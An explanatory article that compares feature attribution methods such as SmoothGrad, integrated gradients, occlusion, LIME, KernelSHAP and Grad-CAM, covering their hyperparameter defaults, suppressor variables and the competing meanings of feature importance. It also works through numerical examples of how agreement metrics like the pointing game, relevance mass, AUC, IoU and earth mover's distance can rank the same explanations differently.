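# Testing feature attribution methods against ground-truth annotations, and whether to tune their settings

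## Feature attribution methods and their settings

A feature attribution method scores each part of a model's input by how much it mattered to the model's output. These parts, called features, can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence, the columns of a table or short stretches of sound. If an image classifier labels a photograph "gazelle", the method returns one score per pixel. Software usually draws the scores as a heatmap, so a person can see whether the high scores fall on the animal or the grass behind it. Practitioners also call the method an explainer and its output an explanation.

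These scores can help people find faults in a model. An engineer might use them to discover that a chest X-ray classifier relies on a marker in the corner of the film. The scores can also help people learn about the world. A biologist might train a model to predict something from DNA sequences and then look at which stretches score highly, hoping for a clue about the biology. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) names both uses.

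Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, write an explainer as a function of three things:

$$a = A(f, x, \mathcal{H})$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of settings, or hyperparameters, that a user chooses before running the explainer. The result $a$ holds one score per feature. Gevaert and colleagues leave out $\mathcal{H}$ and define an attribution method as a function of the model, the input and the output class, which in effect treats every configuration as a separate method.

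Feature attribution methods have two kinds of settings. An approximation setting only controls how closely the explainer estimates a fixed quantity. The most common example is the number of random samples. Using more samples takes more computing time but makes the scores more stable. A question-defining setting changes which quantity the explainer computes, so two users who choose different values will get different scores no matter how much computing time they use.

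### The gradient and SmoothGrad

The simplest explainer is the gradient. Write $S_c(x)$ for the model's score for class $c$. The explanation is the derivative of that score with respect to each pixel:

$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry of the gradient measures how much a tiny change in one pixel would change the score. The gradient has no settings, but whoever draws the heatmap must choose whether to show absolute values and where to cap the few extreme values.

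Gradient maps of ordinary image classifiers look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, offered a reason. They moved an image along a line so short that a person could not tell the two ends apart, and the classifier labelled every image on the way correctly. The derivatives at a single pixel nonetheless swung sharply. If the gradient at any one point is that erratic, a local average should mean more, so SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image $n$ times and averages the gradient maps:

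$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The number of copies $n$ is an approximation setting, because as $n$ grows, the map converges to the gradient of a blurred version of $S_c$. The noise level $\sigma$ is question-defining, because it sets how wide a neighbourhood the average covers, and therefore how much $S_c$ is blurred.

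Smilkov and colleagues chose SmoothGrad's noise level and number of copies by eye. They judged that noise at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values balanced sharpness against structure, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. Library defaults vary. Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch framework, uses 5 copies and a standard deviation of 1.0. Xplique uses 50 copies and a standard deviation of 0.2, and PnPXAI's *SmoothGrad* uses 20 copies and a noise level of 0.1.

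Captum's default noise level of 1.0 can be sensible or far too high, depending on how the pixels are scaled, a preprocessing step separate from the explainer. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the noise is as large as the whole range. Many image models instead take pixels that the user has divided by about 0.225, the usual normalisation for ImageNet (a standard collection of photographs). For those models, 1.0 is roughly 22 per cent of the range, just above the recommended band.

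### Integrated gradients

Gradients have a second weakness, saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates it with a model of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the gradient method attributes nothing to $x$, the only feature, even though the output depends on it.

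Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. This equals $f(2) - f(0)$ because the scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

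A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With five equally spaced steps, each evaluated at its far end, the example gives 0.8; with twenty-five it gives 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are enough in practice. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* defaults to 50 and PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients* to 20. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025), a study of text classifiers, tested values from 50 to 1,000 and chose 300, where performance levelled off. To check their choice, users can have Captum return the gap between the sum of the scores and the difference they should add up to. A large gap is a sign of too few steps.

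No such check exists for the baseline, since completeness holds for every baseline. If $x' = 1$ in the example, the function is already at 1 when the path begins, so the score for the same input and model drops from 1 to 0. Both scores are correct, because they measure the change in the function from different starting points, 0 and 1.

Any pixel that matches the baseline scores zero because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$. With a black baseline, for example, a black ball gets no attribution. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) raises the same objection to zero baselines and mentions uniform random noise as an alternative. Captum and PnPXAI both default to a baseline of zeros, which is black on raw pixels but mid-grey on normalised ImageNet pixels.

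### Occlusion

Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers part of the image, runs the model again and records how far the score fell. Let $x^{(r)}$ be the image with patch $r$ filled in by some neutral value. The drop for that patch is $\Delta_r = f(x) - f(x^{(r)})$. The patch then slides along and the process repeats. Since patches overlap, a pixel's score is the average drop over the set $R_i$ of patches that covered it:

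$$a_i = \frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{r \in R_i} \Delta_r$$

Occlusion has three settings: the patch size, the stride (how far the patch moves each time) and the fill value. The stride mostly affects resolution and the amount of computation. On a 224-by-224-pixel image, a 45-pixel patch with a stride of 9 requires 441 runs of the model, while a stride of 1 requires 32,400.

Patch size can change which features appear important. Suppose a classifier recognises a gazelle if it can find at least one horn. A patch that hides one horn causes no drop in the classifier's score, because the other is still visible, so the heatmap makes the horns look irrelevant. A patch wide enough to hide both does cause a drop, and the heatmap then marks the horns as crucial.

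Captum has no default patch size, so the user has to supply one. PyTorch's tutorial *Model Interpretability using Captum* uses 45 by 45 pixels and advises a size large enough to change how the object looks. That is reasonable advice, but it assumes that the model responds to the object, and whether it does is often what the user wants to find out. xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindow* defaults to a 50-by-50 window and a stride of 20.

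### LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and KernelSHAP also hide parts of the input, but they hide many at once and use a regression to work out which parts were responsible for the model's output. The procedure for an image is as follows.

1. Divide the image into $M$ superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour.
2. Make many masked copies. A list $z$ of ones and zeros records which superpixels each copy keeps and which it hides behind a fill colour.
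3. Run the model on every copy to get its score, $f(z)$ for short.
4. Fit a linear model $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to those scores by minimising the weighted squared error $\sum_z \pi(z)\,[f(z) - g(z)]^2$, usually with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small or few.

The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the score of superpixel $i$. For text, the units are words rather than superpixels.

The two methods differ mainly in the weights $\pi(z)$. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original: $\pi(z) = \exp(-d^2/2w^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between the copy's list and a list of all ones, and $w$ is the kernel width. For images, the LIME package defaults to cosine distance and a width of 0.25. A copy with half its superpixels hidden is then at a distance of about 0.29 and has a weight of 0.50. Narrowing the width to 0.1 reduces that weight to 0.014, so such copies have almost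 no effect on the fit. The width therefore determines how local the explanation is. Xplique's version of LIME defaults to 150 copies, Euclidean distance and a width of 45, whereas the LIME package defaults to 1,000 copies.

The `hide_color` setting determines the colour that fills hidden superpixels, but the package's documentation describes it only as "TODO". If it is unset, the package fills each hidden superpixel with that superpixel's own average colour, so hiding a patch of clear sky barely changes the image.

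KernelSHAP chooses its weights so that the coefficients become Shapley values, an idea from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature joins the others, averaged over every order in which the features could arrive. The weights that achieve this are

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of features the copy keeps. They are largest for copies that keep almost everything or almost nothing. Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even on a trivial model. Sundararajan and colleagues take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, and the Shapley method splits it equally. They concede that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

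In the SHAP library, the user must supply background data, whose values replace those of the hidden features and so serve as the baseline. The default number of model evaluations for $M$ features is $2M + 2{,}048$, which is enough to cover every subset when there are eleven features or fewer. With more features, only a sample of the subsets is evaluated. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation gives the same number and encourages users to experiment with it.

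A less visible setting controls feature selection before the final fit. Up to version 0.47.0, the SHAP library determined automatically whether to select features. Since then it has kept the top ten by default, so an image with fifty superpixels gets at most ten non-zero scores. Upgrading the library may therefore change a researcher's explanation even if everything else stays the same.

### Grad-CAM

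Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) works with the inside of a convolutional network rather than its input. A convolutional layer turns the image into a stack of small grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Write $A^k_{uv}$ for the value of map $k$ at position $(u, v)$, and $Z$ for the number of positions. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each map to get its weight, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

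$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Software then stretches $L_c$ to the size of the image. Bansal and colleagues class methods of this family as having, in principle, no hyperparameters, but the user still has to pick the layer. The convention is to use the last convolutional layer, whose output in ResNet-50, a common image classifier, is a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell covers a block of the image 32 pixels wide, so the stretching contributes a good deal to the smooth blobs typical of Grad-CAM.

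### Settings and defaults

| Explainer | Setting | What it does | Kind | Usual default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | | | |
| SmoothGrad | noisy copies | evens out random variation | approximation | about 50 (Smilkov and colleagues); 5 (Captum); 50 (Xplique); 20 (PnPXAI) |
| SmoothGrad | noise level | sets the width of the neighbourhood | question-defining | 10–20% of input range (Smilkov and colleagues); 1.0 (Captum); 0.2 (Xplique); 0.1 (PnPXAI) |
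| Integrated gradients | steps | sets the fineness of the sum | approximation | 20–300 (Sundararajan and colleagues); 50 (Captum); 20 (PnPXAI) |
| Integrated gradients | baseline input | stands for "absent" | question-defining | black image or zero embedding (Sundararajan and colleagues); zeros (Captum, PnPXAI) |
| Occlusion | patch size | sets how much to hide at once | question-defining | none, user supplies it (Captum); 50 × 50 (xaitk-saliency) |
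| Occlusion | stride | sets resolution and cost | mostly approximation | 1 (Captum); 20 (xaitk-saliency) |
| Occlusion | fill value | stands for "absent" | question-defining | 0 (Captum) |
| LIME (images) | superpixels | define the features | question-defining | quickshift algorithm |
| LIME (images) | fill colour | stands for "absent" | question-defining | average colour of each superpixel |
| LIME (images) | masked copies | steadies the fit | approximation | 1,000 (LIME); 150 (Xplique) |
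| LIME (images) | kernel width | sets how local the fit is | question-defining | 0.25, cosine distance (LIME); 45, Euclidean distance (Xplique) |
| KernelSHAP | background data | stands for "absent" | question-defining | none, user supplies it (SHAP) |
| KernelSHAP | model evaluations | steadies the fit | approximation | 2M + 2,048 (SHAP, Seldon) |
| KernelSHAP | feature selection | limits the non-zero scores | question-defining in effect | top 10 features (SHAP) |
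| Grad-CAM | layer | sets which feature maps to use | question-defining | last convolutional layer |

Integrated gradients, the SHAP variants, LIME and occlusion all use a baseline value to represent an absent feature. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* lists them among the algorithms whose quality depends on this value, and leaves the user to choose it carefully.

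### Judging an explanation

Choosing carefully requires a way to tell better explanations from worse ones. A common approach is to compare the scores with a reference mask, which is the set of features that someone has marked as important, such as the outline of the gazelle. Many authors call this mask the ground truth. Agreement is how well an explanation matches the mask, and other authors call it plausibility or localization.

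Faithfulness, or fidelity, is how well the explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Researchers often test it by deletion. They remove the highest-scoring pixels first and watch the class score, and a steep fall counts in the explanation's favour. (Deletion needs a fill value too, so the test has settings of its own.)

An attribution can disagree with a ground-truth annotation and still be faithful to the model. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. Those leaf pixels count as errors when scored against an outline of the butterfly, even if the classifier used the leaf as a clue and the attribution is therefore accurate. They report that none of the empirical tests they could think of distinguished faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or side effects of altering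 the image, so they turned to axioms.

A user who has a measure can replace a method's default settings, which its authors or software library suggest, with tuned settings, which score best on that measure over a set of examples. To tune occlusion, for example, a user might take 200 photographs with reference masks and split them into 100 tuning examples and 100 test examples. They try ten patch sizes on the tuning examples, keep the one with the highest average agreement, and report its agreement on the test examples. They need separate test examples because the chosen patch size scored highest on the tuning examples partly by luck. The split doesn't help if the masks are wrong about what the model uses, because the tuning and test masks share the same mistake.

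The history of SmoothGrad suggests that default settings also reflect someone's judgement. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged the maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. In effect, they informally checked agreement with the object's location, on a handful of images and one main network. Later users who keep the recommended noise level rely on that judgement, and Bansal and colleagues found that many explainers are highly sensitive to such choices. The settings could be chosen by a method's developers, a library's maintainers, the person who needs the explanation or an automatic search. It is an open question which of them should choose, and whether they should go by agreement with annotations, faithfulness to the model or some other measure.

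## Two meanings of an important feature

A reference mask marks the important features, but people use "important" in two senses. In the first, the model's output depends on the feature, so changing the feature while holding the others fixed changes the output. In the second, the feature is statistically related to the outcome, such as whether a patient has cancer, so knowing its value helps to predict that outcome. A feature can be important in the first sense but not the second, even if the model never makes a mistake. A radiologist who learns that a model's diagnosis depended on a patch of tissue will probably assume, perhaps wrongly, that the patch is related to cancer.

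### A feature that only cancels noise

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two features:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

Here $s$ is the signal that the model should recover and $d$ is a disturbance independent of $s$. For example, one microphone stands near someone talking and picks up speech plus the hum of an air conditioner, while another stands in a corner and picks up only the hum. Subtracting the second recording from the first leaves clean speech.

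If $s = 2$ and $d = 3$, the model receives 5 and 3 and correctly outputs 2. Replacing $x_2$ with 0 changes the output to 5, so the model depends on $x_2$. It depends on $x_2$ as strongly as on $x_1$, because changing either by one unit changes the output by one unit. But $x_2$ carries no information about $s$, so someone who heard only the corner microphone could only guess what the speaker had said.

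Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it helps a model by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model will adjust for age, which makes age a suppressor.

Most of the explainers in the previous section give $x_2$ a substantial score. The gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 5 and −3, which add up to the output of 2 as completeness requires. Occlusion with a fill value of zero and KernelSHAP with a background of zeros give the same pair. These scores contain no estimation error, so more samples or steps won't change them.

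Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out a more general case. Their first feature contains the class label plus noise, their second contains only noise, and the two noises have correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The best possible classifier is linear, with weights in the ratio

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

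If $c = 0.8$ and the first noise is three times as large as the second, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times that of the only informative feature. Keeping only the top-scoring features therefore doesn't remove suppressors. Wilming and colleagues derived non-zero scores for the suppressor under the gradient, LIME, integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP.

They found the same behaviour in pixel flipping, a form of the deletion test for faithfulness. In the microphone example, setting $x_2$ to zero raises the model's average squared error from zero to the average of $d^2$. An explainer that marks $x_2$ therefore scores better on a deletion test but worse against a reference mask containing only $x_1$.

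### The pattern formula

In 2014 Haufe and several co-workers proposed a different score for linear models, which Wilming and colleagues call the pattern. It is the covariance of each feature with the model's output:

$$a = \mathrm{Cov}\big(x, f(x)\big) = \Sigma_x w$$

where $w$ holds the model's weights and $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example the output equals $s$, so the two scores are

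$$a_1 = \mathrm{Cov}(s + d,\, s) = \mathrm{Var}(s), \qquad a_2 = \mathrm{Cov}(d,\, s) = 0$$

The suppressor scores exactly zero. For example, if $s$ has variance 1 and $d$ has variance 4, the rows of $\Sigma_x$ are $(5, 4)$ and $(4, 4)$, and multiplying $\Sigma_x$ by $w = (1, -1)$ gives $(1, 0)$.

The weights describe how to combine the features to recover the signal, while the pattern describes how strongly the recovered signal shows up in each feature. The pattern is closer to what a scientist wants to know about a sensor or a brain region, so brain researchers use the formula. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* applies it to a model that predicts a person's age from connections between brain regions, and takes the covariance with the predicted age rather than the actual age. Gjølbye and colleagues defend the same choice,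 arguing that a covariance with the true label would explain the task rather than the model.

As a result, the pattern is guaranteed to give a suppressor a score of zero only when the model has cancelled the noise completely. Suppose a poorly trained model subtracts only half the hum, so that $f(x) = x_1 - 0.5x_2 = s + 0.5d$. With the same variances, the pattern becomes $(3, 2)$. The suppressor is still unrelated to $s$, but it now has a sizeable score, which is fair because the output now contains hum.

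### The case for marking only features related to the outcome

Haufe and colleagues want explainers to satisfy a condition that they call the statistical association property. Write $y$ for the outcome and $\perp$ for statistical independence. The condition is

$$x_j \text{ receives importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

An explainer breaks the rule if it highlights a feature with no relation to the outcome. They call following the rule necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and they argue for it from how people use explanations. A doctor who checks a model against her own knowledge may reject a good model because the explainer highlights age, which she knows has nothing to do with the disease. A biologist may spend months studying a highlighted gene that has no link with the illness. A hospital looking for something to treat may pick a variable that cannot affect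 the patient's outcome.

In the same paper, Haufe and colleagues complain more broadly that researchers tend to write an algorithm first and let it define importance. LIME's inventors, for instance, never defined which features it should highlight. Haufe and colleagues regard axioms, such as those behind integrated gradients, as sanity checks that leave correctness undefined. They propose starting from what a user needs to know, turning that into a formal requirement, and only then designing a method and testing it on data whose correct explanation is known by construction. They admit that nobody can formally prove the requirement is the right one, so experts and users have to agree on it.

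They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor in any ordinary sense. If the air conditioner stops, $d$ falls from 3 to 0 in both microphones, so $x_1$ falls from 5 to 2, $x_2$ falls from 3 to 0, and the output stays at 2. The output changes to 5 only if somebody sets $x_2$ to 0 and leaves $x_1$ at 5.

### What an auditor would miss

An auditor still needs to know about $x_2$, because the model can fail if that input changes. If the corner microphone breaks and sends zeros, the output jumps from 2 to 5. An auditor who had seen only the pattern scores of 1 and 0 would have had no warning, and might even have recommended removing that microphone to save money. The subtraction also relies on the hum being equally loud at both microphones, so moving either one would bring back some of the error.

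Haufe and colleagues accept part of this. They write that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs may need the set of all features that the model actually uses. But they reply that an auditor still couldn't tell from such a list how the model uses each feature. If a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex, it may be exploiting a link between sex and the outcome, or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from some other feature. This ambiguity is a good reason to want more information than the list provides, but not a reason to leave sex off the list.

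In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare two ways of computing Shapley values and argue that the right choice depends on the application. The interventional version fills in a hidden feature with background values, regardless of the visible features. The observational (or conditional) version fills it in with values that are likely given the visible features.

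In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Interventional Shapley values gave body mass index zero because the model never receives it. Observational values gave it credit because it is correlated with features that the model does receive. So the two meanings can also differ in the other direction, when a feature is related to the outcome but has no effect on the model's output. Chen and colleagues suggest that observational values could reveal when a bank's model tracks a sensitive attribute through correlated features, even though the bank excluded the attribute itself.

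Their evidence for matching the version of Shapley values to the use is uneven. For loans, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But for a linear model, a feature's interventional score equals the change in the prediction when that feature is reset, so the result was close to guaranteed. The second, more informative test used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes because they spread credit to genes the lasso had dropped.

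"True to the data" is a weaker condition than the one Haufe and colleagues ask for. Let $s$ and $d$ be normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance. Given only $x_1 = 5$, the expected output is 2.5, half of $x_1$. Given only $x_2 = 3$, it is 0, the same as with no information. Given both, it is 2. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added gives $x_1$ a score of 2.25 and $x_2$ a score of −0.25. The suppressor's score is much closer to zero than the earlier −3, but it is still not zero.

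Researchers still disagree about which version to prefer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one group that recommends interventional values for almost every use and another that prefers conditional values for risk management, arguing that interventional values involve testing the model on combinations of features that never occur. Much like Chen and colleagues, the paper recommends interventional values for debugging and conditional values for measuring predictive importance. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds drawbacks to both, including that conditional values require an additional model of how the features are related.

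### Association and cause

A feature can be related to the outcome without causing it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

$G$ is the glucose reading, $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams, $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. In their example, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, and what patients eat for breakfast is unrelated to whether they have it.

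If a patient with a reading of 125 ate 100 grams of carbohydrate, breakfast accounts for the whole rise and the probability of diabetes is below 0.01 per cent. If the patient ate nothing, the probability is above 99 per cent. A good model must therefore lower its estimate as $C$ rises, and observational Shapley values give high carbohydrate intake a negative score. The score is negative because $C$ is a suppressor, meaning that it helps the model correct the reading for the effect of breakfast, but it could be misread as evidence that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

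Glucose passes the test of statistical association, but in this example it is an effect of diabetes, not a cause. Lowering the reading would change the model's prediction without curing the disease. A shortcut also passes the test. If one hospital treats sicker patients and stamps its X-rays with a marker, the marker is associated with the disease, so the test does not exclude it.

The property can also rule out too much when it is applied to one feature at a time. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be −1 or +1 at random, and let the outcome be their product. Neither feature alone is related to the outcome, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe make this point themselves and conclude that measuring importance one feature at a time is not enough. (XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of synthetic images, includes a task of this type and counts both shapes as important by construction.) Martin and Haufe's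 own method, cc-Shapley, scores a feature while treating the other features as if an experimenter had set their values, and it gives breakfast a score of zero. The method requires knowing which variables cause which, and in many scientific applications that is what the researcher hopes to find out.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether explainers separate a shortcut from a harmless feature. They trained cat-and-dog classifiers on three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures, making it a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was unrelated to the label and could at most act as a suppressor. The third had no watermarks. The first classifier relied on the shortcut. Its AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which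 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the label. The second classifier's score stayed at about 0.89 whether or not the test pictures had watermarks.

An auditor would want to retrain the first model and leave the second alone, but could not have used the heatmaps to tell which was which. All five explainers, run with default settings, highlighted the watermark in both. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for more than 45 per cent of the variation in the share of importance assigned to the watermark's area. Whether the watermark had been related to the label in training accounted for at most 3 per cent. The explainers also highlighted the watermark for the third model, which had never seen one in training. Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence affects the scores more than anything the model has learned.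 That may be too strong for the third model. Its AUROC dropped from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test pictures had watermarks, so its output did depend on them to some extent.

### Which meaning each use needs

Anyone who wants to find out what happens if an input fails, or which inputs are safe to remove, needs to know which inputs the model depends on, so the mask should include suppressors. The same is true of a rejected loan applicant who asks which changes would alter the bank's decision. An applicant who wants to become less likely to default needs to know what causes default, and neither meaning of importance identifies causes.

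A shortcut is important in both senses, because it predicts the label and the model depends on it. Identifying one also requires someone who knows the task well enough to say that the feature shouldn't count. Checking a model's use of a protected attribute similarly starts with whether the model depends on the attribute, and then requires knowing how the attribute relates to the outcome. In scientific discovery the model is only a tool, so the mask should contain features related to the outcome, alone or in combination. Experiments are then needed to establish which of those features are causes.

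A mask made for one of these purposes can mislead a user who has another. Suppose an engineer wants to know how the microphone system might fail, but tunes integrated gradients against a mask that contains only $x_1$. A baseline of zero gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 5 and −3, which agree poorly with the mask. A baseline that sets $x_1$ to zero and copies $x_2$ from the input gives scores of 5 and 0, which agree perfectly, so the engineer would choose it. The resulting explanation would give $x_2$ a score of 0, even though the failure of that microphone would change the output from 2 to 5.

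## Measuring agreement between an explanation and a reference mask

To compare explanations with a reference mask, researchers reduce each comparison to a number. They use several formulas, which can rank the same explanations differently. A small example shows how. Take an input of six features in a row, such as six short stretches of sound, with features 2 and 3 in the mask. Suppose one explainer, run with three different settings, returns these scores for the same prediction:

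$$A = (0.1,\ 0.5,\ 0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0)$$
$$B = (0,\ 0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.2)$$
$$C = (0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$$

Explanation A concentrates importance on the mask but assigns a little to neighbouring features. B spreads importance evenly across the mask but puts a fifth of the total on feature 6, at the far end. C puts all its importance on feature 2 and misses feature 3.

In the formulas below, $G$ is the set of features in the mask and $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$. The scores are zero or positive.

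### The formulas

**Pointing game.** Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, looked only at the highest-scoring pixel. If it lies on the object, the explanation scores a hit:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

A, B and C all score a hit in the pointing game, which uses only the top-ranked feature. A noisy map therefore scores as well as a clean one if its peak is inside the reference mask.

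**Relevance mass accuracy.** Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, measured the share of all importance that falls inside the mask:

$$\mathrm{Mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} a_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

A scores 0.7, B scores 0.8 and C scores 1.0. Gjølbye and colleagues report the complement, $1 - \mathrm{Mass}$, as the importance mass error. Neither version depends on how importance is distributed within the mask, or on how far from the mask the remaining importance is.

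**Area under the ROC curve (AUC).** This is the same statistic as the AUROC in the previous section, with features in place of photographs. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, applied it to 100-millisecond segments of sound. It compares every feature in the mask with every feature outside it, and counts how often the one in the mask scores higher:

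$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{|G|\,|\bar{G}|}\sum_{i \in G}\sum_{j \notin G}\Big(\mathbf{1}[a_i > a_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a_j]\Big)$$

Here $|\bar{G}|$ is the number of features outside the mask, so the example has eight pairs. A and B score the mask feature higher in all eight, so each has an AUC of 1.0. In C, feature 2 scores higher in its four pairs, but feature 3 ties in its four. Each tie counts as half, so C gets 6/8, or 0.75. AUC depends only on the order of the scores and is highest when every feature in the mask ranks above every feature outside it.

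**Intersection over union (IoU).** The user picks a threshold $t$, keeps the set $S_t$ of features that score at least $t$, and compares that set with the mask:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(t) = \frac{|S_t \cap G|}{|S_t \cup G|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) rewards an explanation for covering the whole mask and nothing else. The result can depend heavily on the threshold a feature's score must reach to count as highlighted. For example, explanations A and B each have an average score of 1/6. With the threshold at the average, A gets an IoU of 1.0 and B gets 0.67. With the threshold at twice the average, A drops to 0.5 because it now misses half the mask, and B rises to 1.0 because it no longer highlights anything outside the mask.

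**Earth mover's distance.** Think of the scores as heaps of earth that someone must move until they lie evenly over the mask. The distance is the least work that this takes:

$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{T \ge 0}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{a_i}{\sum_k a_k}, \qquad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{1}[j \in G]}{|G|}$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the amount moved from feature $i$ to feature $j$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. C has to move half of its importance one step, at a cost of 0.5. A makes several smaller moves that also cost 0.5. B must carry 0.2 over three steps and 0.1 over one, which costs 0.7. Unlike the other measures, this one distinguishes a near miss from a distant one.

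Two papers use the name EMD for scores that run in opposite directions. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) divide the distance by the greatest distance between any two pixels and subtract the result from 1, so higher is better. Gjølbye and colleagues divide without subtracting, so lower is better. Explanation A would get 0.9 in the first paper and 0.1 in the second. A score that looks good can also hide a large error. On the 64-by-64-pixel images in XAI-TRIS, the greatest distance is about 89 pixels, so a score of 0.9 means that the importance is 8.9 pixels out of place on average, which is more than the 8-pixel width of the blocks that make up most of the benchmark's shapes.

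| Measure | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit | all equal |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | C |
| AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 | A and B |
| IoU, threshold at the average | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.5 | A |
| IoU, threshold at twice the average | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | B |
| Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | A and C |

### How the measure affects tuning

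Tuning on mass accuracy would select the settings that produced C, while tuning on IoU would select the settings that produced A or B, depending on the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar reversal with two versions of their explainer, Excitation Backprop. The plain version traces the class score back through the network's positive connections. The contrastive version also makes a map for "not this class" and subtracts it. For an elephant, for example, this leaves only the animal's most distinctive parts. On a standard set of photographs, the contrastive version scored 85.1 per cent in the pointing game, against 79.3 for the plain version. In a second test, they drew a box around the high-scoring pixels and counted an error if its IoU with the annotated box was below 0.5. The contrastive version failed on 57.0 per cent of images, against 38.7 for the plain version. A map that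 highlights only an elephant's head does well in the pointing game, but the box around the head is too small to match a box around the whole animal.

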